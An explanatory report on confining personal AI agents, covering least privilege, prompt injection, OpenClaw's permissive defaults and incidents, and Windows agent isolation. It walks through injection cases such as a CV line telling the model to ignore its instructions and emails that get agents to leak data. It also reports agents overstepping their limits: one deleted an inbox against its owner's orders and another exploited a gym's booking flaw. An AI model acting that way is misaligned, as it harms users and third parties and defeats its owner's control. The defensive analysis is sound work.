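# Limiting what personal AI agents can reach: isolated environments, narrow permissions and insecure defaults

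## Why a personal agent's access is hard to limit

A personal AI agent is software that does computer tasks for one person, such as sorting mail, booking appointments, editing documents and filling in web forms. It uses a large language model, which generates text by predicting what comes next. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is any program the model can call on, such as a mail search or a command line. The agent's software sends the model the user's request and descriptions of the tools. The model replies with a tool call, such as a search of the inbox for a certain name. The software runs the search, adds the result to the text so far and sends everything back to the model, which chooses the next call.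 This repeats until the model signals that it has finished.

Personal agents need access to run errands, and many people grant it. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* cites Menlo's 2026 report on consumer AI, in which 36% of consumers had given agents access to their email, 29% to cloud storage and 27% to calendars. An agent on a person's own computer usually has even wider access. It generally inherits every privilege of the user it works for, according to *From Computer-Use Agents to Agent-Use Computers*. Alpert (2025) argues in *I don't want AI agents controlling my laptop* that this is hard to avoid because people do all their work under one user account, and desktop systems offer no good way to keep an agent out of just the password manager, the bank and a few files of secret keys.

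The alternative is an agent space, an isolated environment that belongs to one agent. It has its own narrow access to the user's data and accounts, and the user can adjust that access. Vendors and researchers have their own names for it. *From Computer-Use Agents to Agent-Use Computers* proposes a version in which the computer treats the agent as a separate user. The agent works in its own home folder, can use only listed commands and network addresses, and has a cap on memory and processing power.

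### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The reasoning behind such designs is the principle of least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder gave its standard statement in 1975, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*: every program and every user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was to limit the damage from accidents and errors. They also noted that when few programs hold a privilege, investigators have fewer to check after it is misused.

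The same paper recommends that access be off by default, with rules that say when to allow it. A mistake in such a rule tends to block something legitimate, and somebody soon complains, whereas a mistake in a list of exclusions leaves something open and may go unnoticed. Even the rule Alpert wished for, access to everything except the bank and the passwords, goes against this recommendation because it lists what to block instead of what to allow.

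Organisations rarely achieve least privilege even for ordinary software. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, cite one vendor's analysis of cloud systems in which accounts used only 1% of the permissions they held. Agents do not reliably limit themselves to the access they need. The paper also cites a study of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases.

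Unused access does harm because of how most computers check access. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines ambient authority as authority that a program uses without selecting it. The paper compares this to doors that have no keys and open automatically for anyone allowed through. When a program asks a Unix system to open a file, it presents no credential for that particular file. The system allows or refuses the request based on whose account the program runs under.

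*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an access-control failure at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare let its compiler, a program that translates code, write to the compiler's own directory so that it could record usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. That user didn't have permission to overwrite the file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's permission, so the billing records were lost.

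Hardy argued that the compiler held authority from two sources and could not indicate which it was using at a given moment. Security engineers now use "confused deputy" for any program that someone tricks into misusing authority it legitimately holds. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. A user who wants output in a file must then supply a capability for that file, and nobody outside the company had one for the billing records. Miller and colleagues caution that a program is open to the same trick if it tries every capability it holds on every request.

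### Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta

A language model in charge of a mailbox is a deputy of this sort, but unlike the compiler, it is vulnerable to prompt injection, an attack in which the model follows instructions contained in text it reads, such as an email. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The model receives the recruiter's request and the CV as one stretch of text, and may act on either.

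Databases once had a similar problem, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ran as a command. Programmers fixed it by passing the text to the database separately from the command. David C doubts that models will ever have an equivalent fix, because they don't separate data from instructions internally and only predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). He therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises designers to use non-AI safeguards to limit what the system can do.

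The damage a prompt injection can do depends on what the agent can reach. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes the dangerous combination as access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. A single connection to an email account provides all three, because the inbox is private, anyone who knows the address can put text into it, and the account can send mail.

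A flaw in Superhuman AI, an email assistant, let an attacker steal a user's private data by sending a message (Willison, 2026). When the user asked for a summary of recent mail, the assistant followed hostile instructions in that message. It collected the contents of dozens of other emails, including financial, legal and medical ones, and put the text in the web address of an image. The address led to the attacker's online form, so loading the "image" submitted the data. Superhuman has fixed the flaw. The attack required access to private emails, exposure to hostile instructions and a way to send data out. Willison considers the last of these the easiest to remove without making the product useless. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which reached personal accounts in June 2026, does this by limiting outbound network requests, but injected text can still distort ChatGPT's answers.

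In *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, Mascellino (October 2026) reported that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to manipulate both the human recipient and an AI assistant.

Models have become much harder to attack with prompt injection. Willison reports a test that Anthropic commissioned of its coding agent, Claude Code, in a mode where a second model screens each action. None of 720 injection attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models. In a public challenge, some 6,000 emailed attempts failed to extract a secret from a personal agent. These results are strong, but they do not settle how much access is safe. Even if the 720 trials were independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of about 0.4%. The trials also drew on only 72 scenarios, and an attacker can keep inventing new ones. Within weeks,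 the researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on the same mode that worked 80% of the time. It led the agent to unpack an archive and run code that silently loaded a hostile file. The model never followed a hidden instruction, so training it to ignore such instructions would not have helped. TechRadar describes another attack, in which researchers at Salt Labs emailed a disguised piece of code to a mailbox connected to the agent Manus. The agent ran the code while decoding it and warned the owner afterwards. Manus has since patched the flaw.

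An agent can also do damage without an attacker. Willison distinguishes accidents, such as deleting the wrong files or clearing a live database, from attacks in which the agent follows instructions someone else has smuggled in. *From Computer-Use Agents to Agent-Use Computers* mentions a Google agent that wiped a user's entire disk by mistake. Better resistance to injection would not help that user. Backups would, but they can't undo the leak of a tax return. Narrow access helps against both accidents and attacks, because the agent can't use permissions it doesn't have.

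### A dinner invitation

Suppose a user asks an agent to find an evening for dinner with a friend, email the friend an invitation and attach the restaurant's menu from a file on the user's laptop. The agent needs very little access to do this.

| Step | Least access | What broad access adds |
|---|---|---|
| Find an evening | Free and busy times for the next two weeks, for the user and, if shared, the friend | Titles, guests and notes of every appointment, and the power to change them |
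| Address the invitation | One contact's email address | The whole address book and all past correspondence |
| Send it | Permission to send one message to that address | Permission to write to anyone, and to read, forward and delete all mail |
| Attach the menu | Permission to read one file | Every file on the disk, including tax records and stored keys |

If the friend answers by email, the agent also needs to read that one conversation.

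Suppose the agent instead has access to the whole mailbox and disk. A few days earlier, a stranger sent the user an email containing hidden instructions for AI assistants, signed with a common first name that the friend happens to share. When the agent searches the mailbox by name for the friend's address, it also finds the stranger's email. One instruction, which Willison uses as an example, is to forward any password-reset emails to an outside address and delete the originals. Another is to send any file with "tax" or "passport" in its name. If the model complies, the stranger gets those files and can take over accounts that rely on that mailbox. The agent then sends the invitation as planned, and the user sees that the dinner has been arranged.

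With the access in the middle column, the agent never sees the stranger's email. The menu could still carry an injection, since the user may have downloaded it from a website, but the worst the agent could do is send the friend an odd message containing the menu and a list of free evenings. The same limits also prevent mistakes such as attaching the tax return or writing to a different person with the same first name.

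### Four places to set the limits

The most familiar place to limit an agent's access is the machine it runs on. A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses the code inside can reach. Sandboxes are often built with containers. A container gives code its own view of the file system but shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with other programs. A virtual machine simulates a whole computer with its own kernel, so code that breaks through that kernel still faces another barrier. Saltzer and Schroeder described an early form of isolation, in which hardware checks every memory reference against a permitted range and only a supervising program can change the range.

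In the dinner case, a sandbox that contains only the menu protects the rest of the laptop. It does not protect the mailbox, which sits on a mail provider's servers, or stop data that the user places inside the sandbox from leaking out. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025) describes a container that holds a file of credentials and can browse untrusted websites, which gives the agent the whole trifecta of sensitive data, untrusted content and a way to send data out.

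An agent's credentials, the passwords and tokens it uses to access online services, need their own limits. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant that reaches the code-hosting site GitHub through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that agents use to call outside tools. With one widely used type of token, the agent can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can access. Summarising the open issues in a single repository takes two read-only tools. A narrower token would be enough for that task, but if the user then asks the agent to fix a fault in the code, it needs permission to write.

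How narrow a credential can be depends on the permissions that each online account offers. If a mail provider lets an agent read either all of a user's mail or none of it, the user cannot share just one conversation. Most personal accounts set this limit through OAuth scopes, the named permissions that a user grants to an outside application. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists finer distinctions that an agent needs: which tools it can see, whether the current step calls for a given tool, which recipient or file the call names, how much data comes back, and how much authority passes to any helper agent. For example, a user may want an agent to send email only to one friend. If the mail service cannot restrict recipients, software between the agent and the service has to enforce that limit.

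Data can still flow between these places, and permissions that look harmless one at a time can be dangerous together. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) argues that reviewing each permission separately will miss this risk when an agent reads from one system, transforms the result and writes to another. Reading a tax return and emailing a friend are each harmless, for example, but an agent that can do both could email the tax return. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote of "putting strings on information", so that a tax adviser, for example, could see someone's income but not pass it to a mailing-list firm. They judged the mechanisms for this in 1975 rare and incomplete. For agents, David C's post relays a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. An agent reading a stranger's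 email would then have no more power over the mailbox than the stranger has. The rule would have stopped the theft in the dinner example, but it would also leave the agent able to do little with mail from strangers beyond reading it.

### Why phone permissions do not carry over

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) explains why the permission system that smartphones use for a similar problem does not transfer to personal agents. On Android, the makers of the operating system define a set of permissions, and each app's developer selects the ones the app needs and presents them to the user. This works because an app does a fixed set of things. Its developer knows them in advance, and outsiders can inspect the code to see whether a flashlight app has any use for the address book.

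A personal agent's permissions are hard to set in advance because its job is whatever the user types next. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent told to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects, that the work is done. The agent should have access only to that issue and its comment box, but nobody could have specified this before the user gave the instruction. If the user next asks for a summary of the issue, the agent still needs to read it but no longer needs to write. The software could clear the agent's working text and start again with new permissions, which is safe but discards the information the agent has gathered. If the software keeps the text, it must set new permissions while the model's input still contains text written by strangers.

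A fixed set of permissions avoids these decisions by covering every errand in advance. For an agent that arranges dinners on Monday, files expenses on Tuesday and answers the landlord on Wednesday, that means access to nearly the whole mailbox and disk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) instead calls for access that covers the current task and changes with it, with explicit authorisation for any increase. Someone or something then has to decide which permissions each task needs. Users can do this through approval prompts, but the prompts constantly interrupt them. Software can infer the permissions from the request, but *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that requests are often ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt may ask for more access than the user intended. Saltzer and Schroeder had already found that changing permissions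 while programs ran was much harder than setting them once. They also expected people to make errors whenever they had to translate what they wanted to protect into a very different technical language. The user arranging a dinner thinks of a friend, an evening and a menu, and would have to translate these into permissions.

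## OpenClaw: a personal agent that runs unconfined by default

OpenClaw is a free, open-source personal agent that people install on their own computers and direct through messaging apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. It can read mail, use a browser, run programs and do scheduled jobs while its owner is away. Peter Steinberger, a software developer, launched it in November 2025 as Clawdbot and renamed it twice. According to Xakep, a Russian computer-security magazine, he built it within weeks using AI-written code and little testing, and it became the fastest-growing repository in GitHub's history. On 15 February 2026 Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and planned to hand the project to an independent foundation (Willison, 2026). TechSpot (2026) reports that the project moved to a nonprofit foundation in July.

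OpenClaw is a clear example of ambient authority because, as installed, the agent can do nearly anything its owner's account can do. Its developers publish the default settings and their reasons for them.

### The Gateway, channels and skills

OpenClaw's central part is the Gateway, a program that runs continuously on the owner's machine. According to the documentation, it holds the connections to messaging apps, the settings, the credentials and the agent's memory. Suppose the owner sends the dinner request from the earlier example over WhatsApp. The Gateway checks whether this sender may talk to the agent, then starts the usual loop of model and tool calls. It applies its rules to each call and runs the tool either directly on its own machine, in a sandbox, or on another device the owner has paired with it. The owner receives the final answer in WhatsApp.

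The most powerful tool, exec, can run any shell command the owner could type at a command line. Owners can also add skills that let the agent control, for example, a smart home or a cryptocurrency wallet. Many skills come from ClawHub, the project's public library. Goldman (2026) points out in *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents* that the agent chooses when to use each skill and how to combine them, so a small mistake in permissions can quickly become serious. Plugins also extend the agent, but they run inside the Gateway's process and so share its access.

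OpenClaw keeps most of its secrets in one folder. According to a May 2026 copy of OpenClaw's security guide, the folder includes WhatsApp login data, keys for AI models, OAuth tokens and transcripts of past conversations. The guide advises owners to block other accounts on the machine from reading the folder. This does not keep the agent out, because its commands normally run under the same account as the Gateway.

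### What is on and what is off

The defaults below come from OpenClaw's documentation as it stood between September and November 2026, chiefly *Security trust model*, *Exec approvals* and *Security*.

| Setting | Default | Exceptions and options |
|---|---|---|
| Shell commands on the owner's machine | Any command runs, without an approval prompt | The owner can require prompts, list permitted commands or block them all |
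| Sandbox | Off | The owner must configure it |
| Connections to the Gateway | Only from the same machine | Container images accept outside connections by default |
| Direct messages from unknown senders | The sender receives a pairing code, and the agent ignores the message until the owner approves the sender | A few workplace channels trust every member |
| Group chats | Only groups on the owner's list, usually only when someone mentions the agent | The owner can open them to anyone |
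| Outgoing chat messages | An agent with the messaging tool can write to any conversation on any connected service | The owner can confine it to one service or conversation |

The project describes its defaults as conservative, which is fair for connections and unknown senders because these settings strictly limit who can contact the agent. The description doesn't fit commands, since the settings place few limits on what the agent can do after someone contacts it.

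OpenClaw's rule on commands may once have been stricter, since an April 2026 copy of its *Exec approvals* described running without prompts as "now the default host behavior". In a security roadmap on OpenClaw's blog in May, the developers objected that prompts arrive faster than anyone can read them, and that after a few minutes users switch to "YOLO mode", the project's name for running commands without approval. This is a good argument for fewer prompts, but it does not explain why the sandbox is off, because a sandbox limits the agent without prompting the user.

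OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO* describes a compromise that the developers have since added. In "auto" mode, a command on the owner's list of permitted commands runs at once. A second model reviews any other command, along with its arguments and the folder it would run in. This model can allow a low-risk command to run once, and anything uncertain goes to the owner. Owners have to turn this mode on, and the developers wrote that they were not changing the default.

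### The single trusted operator

The project defends these defaults on the grounds that OpenClaw serves one owner who trusts it with the machine. Steinberger wrote on OpenClaw's blog that it is "built for one trusted person per agent". Anyone else the owner allows to message the agent shares its access to tools, so people who do not trust each other need separate Gateways, ideally on separate machines or user accounts. On this view, when a command runs without a prompt, the owner is simply using their own computer. The documentation calls the default "intentional UX" (user experience).

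This reasoning rules out many complaints. Steinberger counted 1,309 security advisories between 10 January and 30 April 2026, of which the project published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. Some of the rejected reports showed only that someone who already holds the access token can misuse it, or that the agent runs commands, which gives no new power to an owner who can already type them.

Prompt injection is different because the hostile text comes from someone other than the trusted owner. If the stranger in the dinner example messages the agent on WhatsApp, the stranger gets a pairing code and the model never sees the message. But if the stranger emails the owner, the agent may find that email while searching for the friend's address. Pairing does not apply, because the stranger did not message the agent. The security guide acknowledges that web pages, emails and attachments can carry hostile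 instructions even when only the owner can message the agent. Under the default settings, a model that follows such an instruction can run any command the owner's account can run.

The project closes reports of prompt injection unless the attack also bypasses a policy, a login or a sandbox. This is a defensible way to sort bug reports, since no patch makes a model immune to injection. However, the document that sets this rule also advises designers to assume that someone can manipulate the model and to limit the resulting damage. A default installation has no sandbox or command restrictions to bypass, so if instructions hidden in an email led the agent to wipe the owner's files, the project would not count this as a vulnerability.

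OpenClaw tries to make prompt injection less likely. It labels outside text as untrusted before the model sees it, and removes character sequences that could pass for the start of a new speaker's turn. The guide tells owners to use the strongest current models. But owners can choose any model, including small ones that run on a laptop, which the guide warns are much easier to manipulate.

In the paper *Agents of Chaos*, which circulated in February 2026, twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and found serious failures. Steinberger complained that they had disabled guardrails, used administrator rights, allowed broad shell access and left out the sandbox, then presented the results as what ordinary users get. The first two objections may be fair, but broad shell access and no sandbox are the documented defaults.

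### Turning on the sandbox

OpenClaw's optional sandbox moves the tools that run commands and handle files into a container, while the Gateway stays outside. The standard container has no network connection and cannot change its own system files. The agent's programs run in it as an ordinary user, with none of the administrator powers that Linux calls capabilities (unrelated to Hardy's capabilities). By default the container has none of the owner's files, nor even the agent's usual working folder, which the owner can share for reading only or for reading and writing. The owner can add other folders too, but cannot switch off a block on those that hold credentials or system files.

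OpenClaw's sandbox requires container software, which is Docker by default. Setting `agents.defaults.sandbox.mode` to `all` in OpenClaw's configuration file sandboxes every conversation, while `non-main` leaves the owner's main conversation outside the sandbox. The command `openclaw sandbox explain` shows which settings are in effect.

These steps are obscure to most people who aren't programmers, and they can go wrong without the owner noticing. An owner can fill in all the Docker settings but leave the sandbox mode off, which means the settings have no effect. OpenClaw's security audit checks for this mistake. The Docker installation page of openskynet, a fork of OpenClaw, describes a setup script that switches the sandbox mode back to off if it cannot finish preparing the sandbox. An owner who misses this change could wrongly believe the agent is confined.

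Like any sandbox on the owner's machine, this one protects local files better than it protects the mailbox. A skill that fetches mail by running a command needs a network connection and a key to the account, and the standard container has neither. Once the owner supplies both, the agent in the container has the lethal trifecta again. It may also send chat messages, since the Gateway delivers those through its own connections. Plugins and the Gateway run outside the sandbox, and the elevated mode setting lets chosen users run commands outside it too. Steinberger lists sandbox bypasses among the bugs the project has fixed.

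### Incidents in early 2026

OpenClaw's first months produced several kinds of failure.

**Malicious skills.** At first, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish on ClawHub. Xakep reports that the company Koi Security audited all 2,857 skills then available and found 341 malicious ones, which it linked to a campaign named ClawHavoc. More than 230 malicious packages appeared on ClawHub and GitHub between 27 January and 1 February 2026. The instructions for each malicious skill repeatedly mentioned AuthTool, a program the skill supposedly needed. On a Mac, installing AuthTool meant running a disguised command that downloaded the Atomic password stealer, which collected browser passwords, the Mac's stored keys, cryptocurrency wallets and cloud credentials. On Windows, the malware came in a password-protected archive.

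Steinberger first responded that the project could not check so many submissions and that users were responsible for their own safety. Under pressure, the project arranged for the scanning service VirusTotal to check every upload and rescan active skills daily. According to OpenClaw's blog, ClawHub now also scans each skill for hidden instructions and gives it a card showing its function and origin. Scanning reduces the number of bad skills but does not limit what a skill can do once it gets through. A sandbox would contain a download that the agent runs inside it, but would not protect an owner who pastes the command into an ordinary terminal.

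**Exposed installations.** In a quick search, Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages open to the internet, Krebs on Security (2026) reported in March. Through a misconfigured page, an outsider could read every credential the agent used and months of private messages. According to Xakep, O'Reilly examined a few dozen installations by hand and found eight with no protection. The company SecurityScorecard first reported more than 220,000 installations reachable over the internet, and later more than 780,000. Many of these may have required a password, so the figures are not directly comparable with O'Reilly's eight.

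Xakep blames the exposure on a default that let the Gateway accept connections from anywhere. The project's documentation contradicts this for ordinary installations, and so does Xakep's account of another flaw, which describes the Gateway as accepting connections only from its own machine by default. Container images are a documented exception and may explain some of the exposure. Another cause was reverse proxies, programs that receive internet traffic and pass it to a local service. The Gateway trusted local connections automatically, and behind a badly configured proxy, every visitor from the internet seemed to be local. By May the security guide described a fix in which the Gateway no longer treats traffic from an unlisted proxy as local, and rejects it if no login is set up.

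**Stolen tokens and hostile websites.** OpenClaw Hunt, a third-party site, lists CVE-2026-25253 among the flaws that OpenClaw fixed in early 2026. This flaw, rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity, let an attacker steal an authentication token and then run code on the victim's machine. The theft was serious because the Gateway's shared token gives its holder full control, with no narrower level of access. In late February, the company Oasis Security disclosed another flaw, which it named ClawJacked. A malicious website open in the owner's browser could connect to the Gateway, guess its password and take over the agent. Restricting connections to the same machine did not prevent this, because the browser was running on that machine.

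**Summer Yue's inbox.** In late February, Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, described on X how her OpenClaw agent began deleting her email in bulk, even though she had told it to "confirm before acting". She messaged it to stop but could not halt it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini hosting it. Feig, in *Your OpenClaw agents can empty your inbox and leak your data*, puts the loss at hundreds of emails.

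There was no attacker in this case, so pairing and local-only connections were irrelevant. Yue's instruction was only text for the model to take into account, and no software outside the model enforced it. Feig, whose company Merge sells tools for connecting software, recommends revoking the agent's delete permission at the email account, so that it cannot delete anything whatever the model does. That would have prevented the loss, but a sandbox on the Mac mini might not have, because the messages were in an online account that the agent had permission to use.

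TechSpot describes another accident from the summer, in which an Australian man asked his OpenClaw agent to book a morning gym class. Without being asked to, the agent found and exploited a flaw in the gym's booking software to jump the queue. Limiting the agent's access to the man's own files would have made no difference, because the harm fell on the gym and its other members.

### Version 2.0 and later changes

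The project released version 2026.8.1 in August 2026 and called it OpenClaw 2.0. The developers set out to simplify installation, as they explained on OpenClaw's blog, and ended up reworking most of the software. Setup now begins by searching the computer for the owner's existing AI accounts, keys and local models. It leaves most other settings for later, when the owner can change them by talking to the agent. This makes OpenClaw easier to start, even for an owner who has never thought about the sandbox. Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* reports that setup now also stops any network installation that would expose OpenClaw without a login.

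Credentials are better protected. According to the release's security notes, *v2026.8.1* (2026), OpenClaw can deliver a protected credential to a supported service without putting it in text the model reads. An injected instruction then cannot get the model to repeat the credential. But the agent can still use the access the credential provides, so protecting a mail key does not stop the agent from forwarding mail. Owners can also connect the password manager 1Password.

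The release also lets the user give each conversation one of four levels of access: read-only, guarded, workspace or full. Only administrators can grant full access. This comes close to the adjustable limits of an agent space, since one conversation can work in a single folder while another has wider access. But existing conversations with no level set keep their old access. Approval for a command that runs a script now covers only the exact script the owner reviewed, so a later change to the script cancels the approval.

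Version 2.0 left the sandbox off by default, and commands on the owner's machine still run without prompts. It also introduced shared conversations, in which an administrator can let other people watch or take part. Help Net Security reports that the developers do not regard those sharing controls as a security boundary.

The project has since loosened a default that affects owners with several agents. In OpenClaw's *v2026.9.2* (2026), released in September, agents with the relevant tools can read and search the conversations of every other agent on the same Gateway unless the owner restricts them. An agent that reads web pages could therefore look through the transcripts of an agent that handles the owner's taxes. A sandboxed agent cannot read other agents' conversations this way, but agents outside the sandbox can still read its transcripts. Owners who want to keep their agents separate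 have to narrow these settings or run a Gateway for each agent.

OpenClaw made one smaller default stricter during the year. According to its *Exec approvals* page in May, a command that needed approval could by default go ahead if OpenClaw had no way to show the prompt. By July, OpenClaw refused such commands unless the owner had chosen otherwise. This change helps only owners who have turned approvals on. The documentation still listed the sandbox as off by default on 9 September, and on 25 November it still said that commands ran on the owner's machine without prompts by default.

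## Windows: a separate account and desktop for each agent

Because OpenClaw's commands normally run under its owner's account, the operating system treats them as if the owner had typed them. In October 2025 Microsoft announced the agent workspace for Windows 11, which instead gives each agent its own account and desktop. The first agent to use it was Copilot Actions, which operates ordinary programs by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Its tasks include cropping a set of images and renaming a batch of files, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft is adding an 'experimental agentic features' toggle to Windows 11*.

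### An account, a session and a record

Windows already keeps people who share a computer out of one another's files by giving each person an account and each file or folder an access control list of the accounts that may read or change it. When a program tries to open a file, Windows checks the list for the account the program runs under. The agent workspace applies the same check to agents. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) explains that an agent gets a standard account, without administrator powers, and that a user can share files with it as they would with a relative or colleague who uses the computer.

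An agent with a separate account still has ambient authority, because Windows grants access based on the account, not the task. But if a stranger manipulates the agent through an email, the agent can misuse only what its own account can reach, and a new account starts with little access.

Windows also gives the agent its own session, the environment that holds a signed-in user's desktop, open programs and clipboard. File permissions do not stop programs in the same session from interfering with each other. For example, one program can read a password that the user has just copied, or send clicks to another program's window. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) lists false input of this kind, fake windows and leaks between sessions as attacks that separate sessions make harder. A separate desktop also lets the agent move its own pointer while the user keeps working.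 The user can watch the agent and take over at any point.

Separate accounts also help show who did what. Microsoft attributes every action in the workspace to the agent's identity, so if a folder of photographs disappears, the system's records can show whether the agent deleted it. In a default OpenClaw installation, the deletion would appear under the owner's account. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), the support page for the workspace, also calls for an audit log that would reveal tampering, but as a principle rather than a finished feature. Each agent has its own workspace and permissions, and access a user gives to one does not extend to the others.

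A full virtual machine would isolate the agent more strongly. The agent's session shares a kernel with the user's session, so hostile code that exploits a flaw in that kernel could reach the user's files. Windows has included a virtual machine for years, Windows Sandbox, which IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox* describes as a temporary desktop for trying out software without installing it on the main system. Microsoft argues that the lighter design is more efficient because the workspace uses memory and processing power only as the agent needs them. The agent can also use programs already on the computer, which a fresh virtual machine would lack. Microsoft has committed to defending the workspace under its usual criteria for security fixes, so it should treat any escape from it as a vulnerability and repair it.

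### One choice for six folders

In October 2025 Microsoft wrote that an agent would reach only what the user had explicitly shared. In the test builds that followed in November, turning on one setting, "Experimental agentic features", allowed an agent in the workspace to get permission to read and change files in the user's Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Pictures, Music and Videos folders. Windows Latest's *Windows 11 AI Agent feature* (2025) found the setting in build 26220.7262. Anyone who wanted to keep agents out of those folders had to turn the whole feature off.

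By 5 December Microsoft had documented a finer control, available from build 26100.7344. Windows now asks the user for consent by default when an agent requests files in the six folders. Each agent also has a settings page with three options:

- **Allow always:** the agent can use the six folders whenever it needs to.
- **Ask every time:** Windows prompts the user whenever the agent needs them.
- **Never allow:** Windows refuses every request.

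This was an improvement, because a user can now give one agent access to files and refuse another. But the choice still covers all six folders together. In the dinner example, the agent needs to read one menu, which is probably in Downloads. To allow that, the user must also give it access to Documents, where many people keep tax returns, and Pictures, which may include a photograph of a passport. There is no read-only option, so an agent that has to read the menu can also overwrite it. According to the support page, an agent's privileges should be "granular, specific and time bound". Asking every time helps make access time bound, but three options for a group of six folders are not very granular.

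The separate account protects the rest of the user's profile better. Browsers usually keep saved passwords and login cookies in a different part of the profile, and programmers often keep secret keys in separate folders. An agent in the workspace can't access these unless the user grants it access. As long as the user hasn't saved secrets in Documents, this comes close to what Alpert wanted, which was to keep an agent out of a few dangerous places without giving up the computer's ordinary account.

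A user can narrow the agent's access by choosing "Never allow" for the six folders, putting only the menu in a new folder, and sharing that folder with the agent through Windows' normal file permissions. This is possible because the agent's account works like any other. But few people have ever edited an access control list, and the settings page does not do it for them.

An agent also gets some access automatically. It can open any folder that all signed-in accounts on the computer can open, such as the public folders Windows provides for sharing files. It can also use every program installed for all users. To limit this, Microsoft advises installing programs only for particular people or agents. An agent that can use a program can't always reach the program's data. For example, a mail program started under the agent's account will usually not be signed in to the user's mailbox, so the agent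 needs another way to handle the dinner invitation. One option is an agent connector, an MCP server that links an agent to a Windows program or system tool. In the December builds, connectors registered with Windows run inside the workspace by default, and Windows asks for permission before an agent uses them. The mail provider, not Windows, determines what the agent can then do in an online mailbox.

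### Microsoft's warning and its critics

The feature is off by default, and Windows creates no agent accounts until someone turns it on. Only an administrator can do so, and the setting then applies to everyone who uses the computer.

On the support page, Microsoft warns that models may hallucinate and produce unexpected results. It also warns that "cross-prompt injection", its term for prompt injection through a document or the screen, could result in data being stolen or malware being installed. It recommends that people understand these risks before they enable an agent.

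The warning did little to win over people who already thought Windows had too much AI. *Microsoft tries to head off the “novel security risks” of Windows 11 AI agents*, a press report on the support page, objects that agents make errors and often carry on as if they knew what they were doing. HotHardware's *Microsoft Responds To Security Concerns Over Windows 11's Agentic AI Shift* summarises Microsoft's answer to critics as four principles: agents have their own accounts, their privileges are limited, a trusted source must sign their software, and their design must protect privacy.

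Signing lets Windows block a malicious agent by revoking its signature, which would have been useful against the password stealers on ClawHub. It doesn't help when a properly signed agent reads a document containing malicious instructions, because the agent's software is still what its publisher intended. The separate account then has to limit the damage. The four principles also don't address the objection about confident mistakes. Copilot could misunderstand a request and rename a thousand photographs in a folder it has permission to change.

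Microsoft's remaining defence against such mistakes is supervision. Users can follow each step, and Copilot Actions may ask for approval before sensitive ones. But Microsoft also promotes the workspace as letting the agent work in the background, and a user who has minimised the window is not checking file names. On its support page, Microsoft sets the goal that users approve every request for their data and every action, but "Allow always" removes approval of data requests altogether.

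The workspace's documented settings for each agent cover folders and connectors but don't include a list of web addresses the agent may contact. This matters for prompt injection because an agent with access to the six folders could read a hostile file in Downloads, find a tax return in Documents and have a way to send it out. That combination is called the lethal trifecta. Microsoft's next system also lets developers restrict network access.

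### Microsoft Execution Containers

Microsoft Execution Containers, or MXC, is a tool that developers build into their own programs to confine agents and the code that agents write. Microsoft announced a preview in June 2026 and made MXC generally available on 7 October. The October announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, gives the example of a coding agent that has to update a website. The agent needs to read and change the site's code, and it may need to read the live server's settings to see how the site runs. Without a container, the agent might change those settings to finish faster, and break the site. With MXC, the developer lists the code as readable and writable and the settings as read-only. If the agent tries to change the settings, the operation should fail, and the agent cannot edit the list.

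Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* describes four kinds of isolation that MXC can use to enforce such a list.

| Container | How it isolates | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Restricts what one program and its code can reach | Quick jobs, such as running code a model has just written |
| Session | Gives the agent a separate account, desktop and clipboard | Long tasks and work in graphical programs |
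| Linux | Runs Linux tools in a container on Windows | Software development |
| MicroVM (experimental) | Uses a small virtual machine that the hardware helps to isolate | Riskier work, such as running untrusted code |

Process containers are the lightest and also work on macOS and Linux. Session containers exist only on Windows and use the same separation as the agent workspace. Open Source Watch's *Windows Developers get a Built-In Linux Container Runtime* explains that Windows runs the Linux containers inside a Linux virtual machine, so they are more isolated than their name suggests. Microsoft's stated reason for adding microVMs is research finding that language models are getting better at escaping from sandboxes. A microVM offers a stronger boundary than a process container and takes fewer resources than a full virtual machine.

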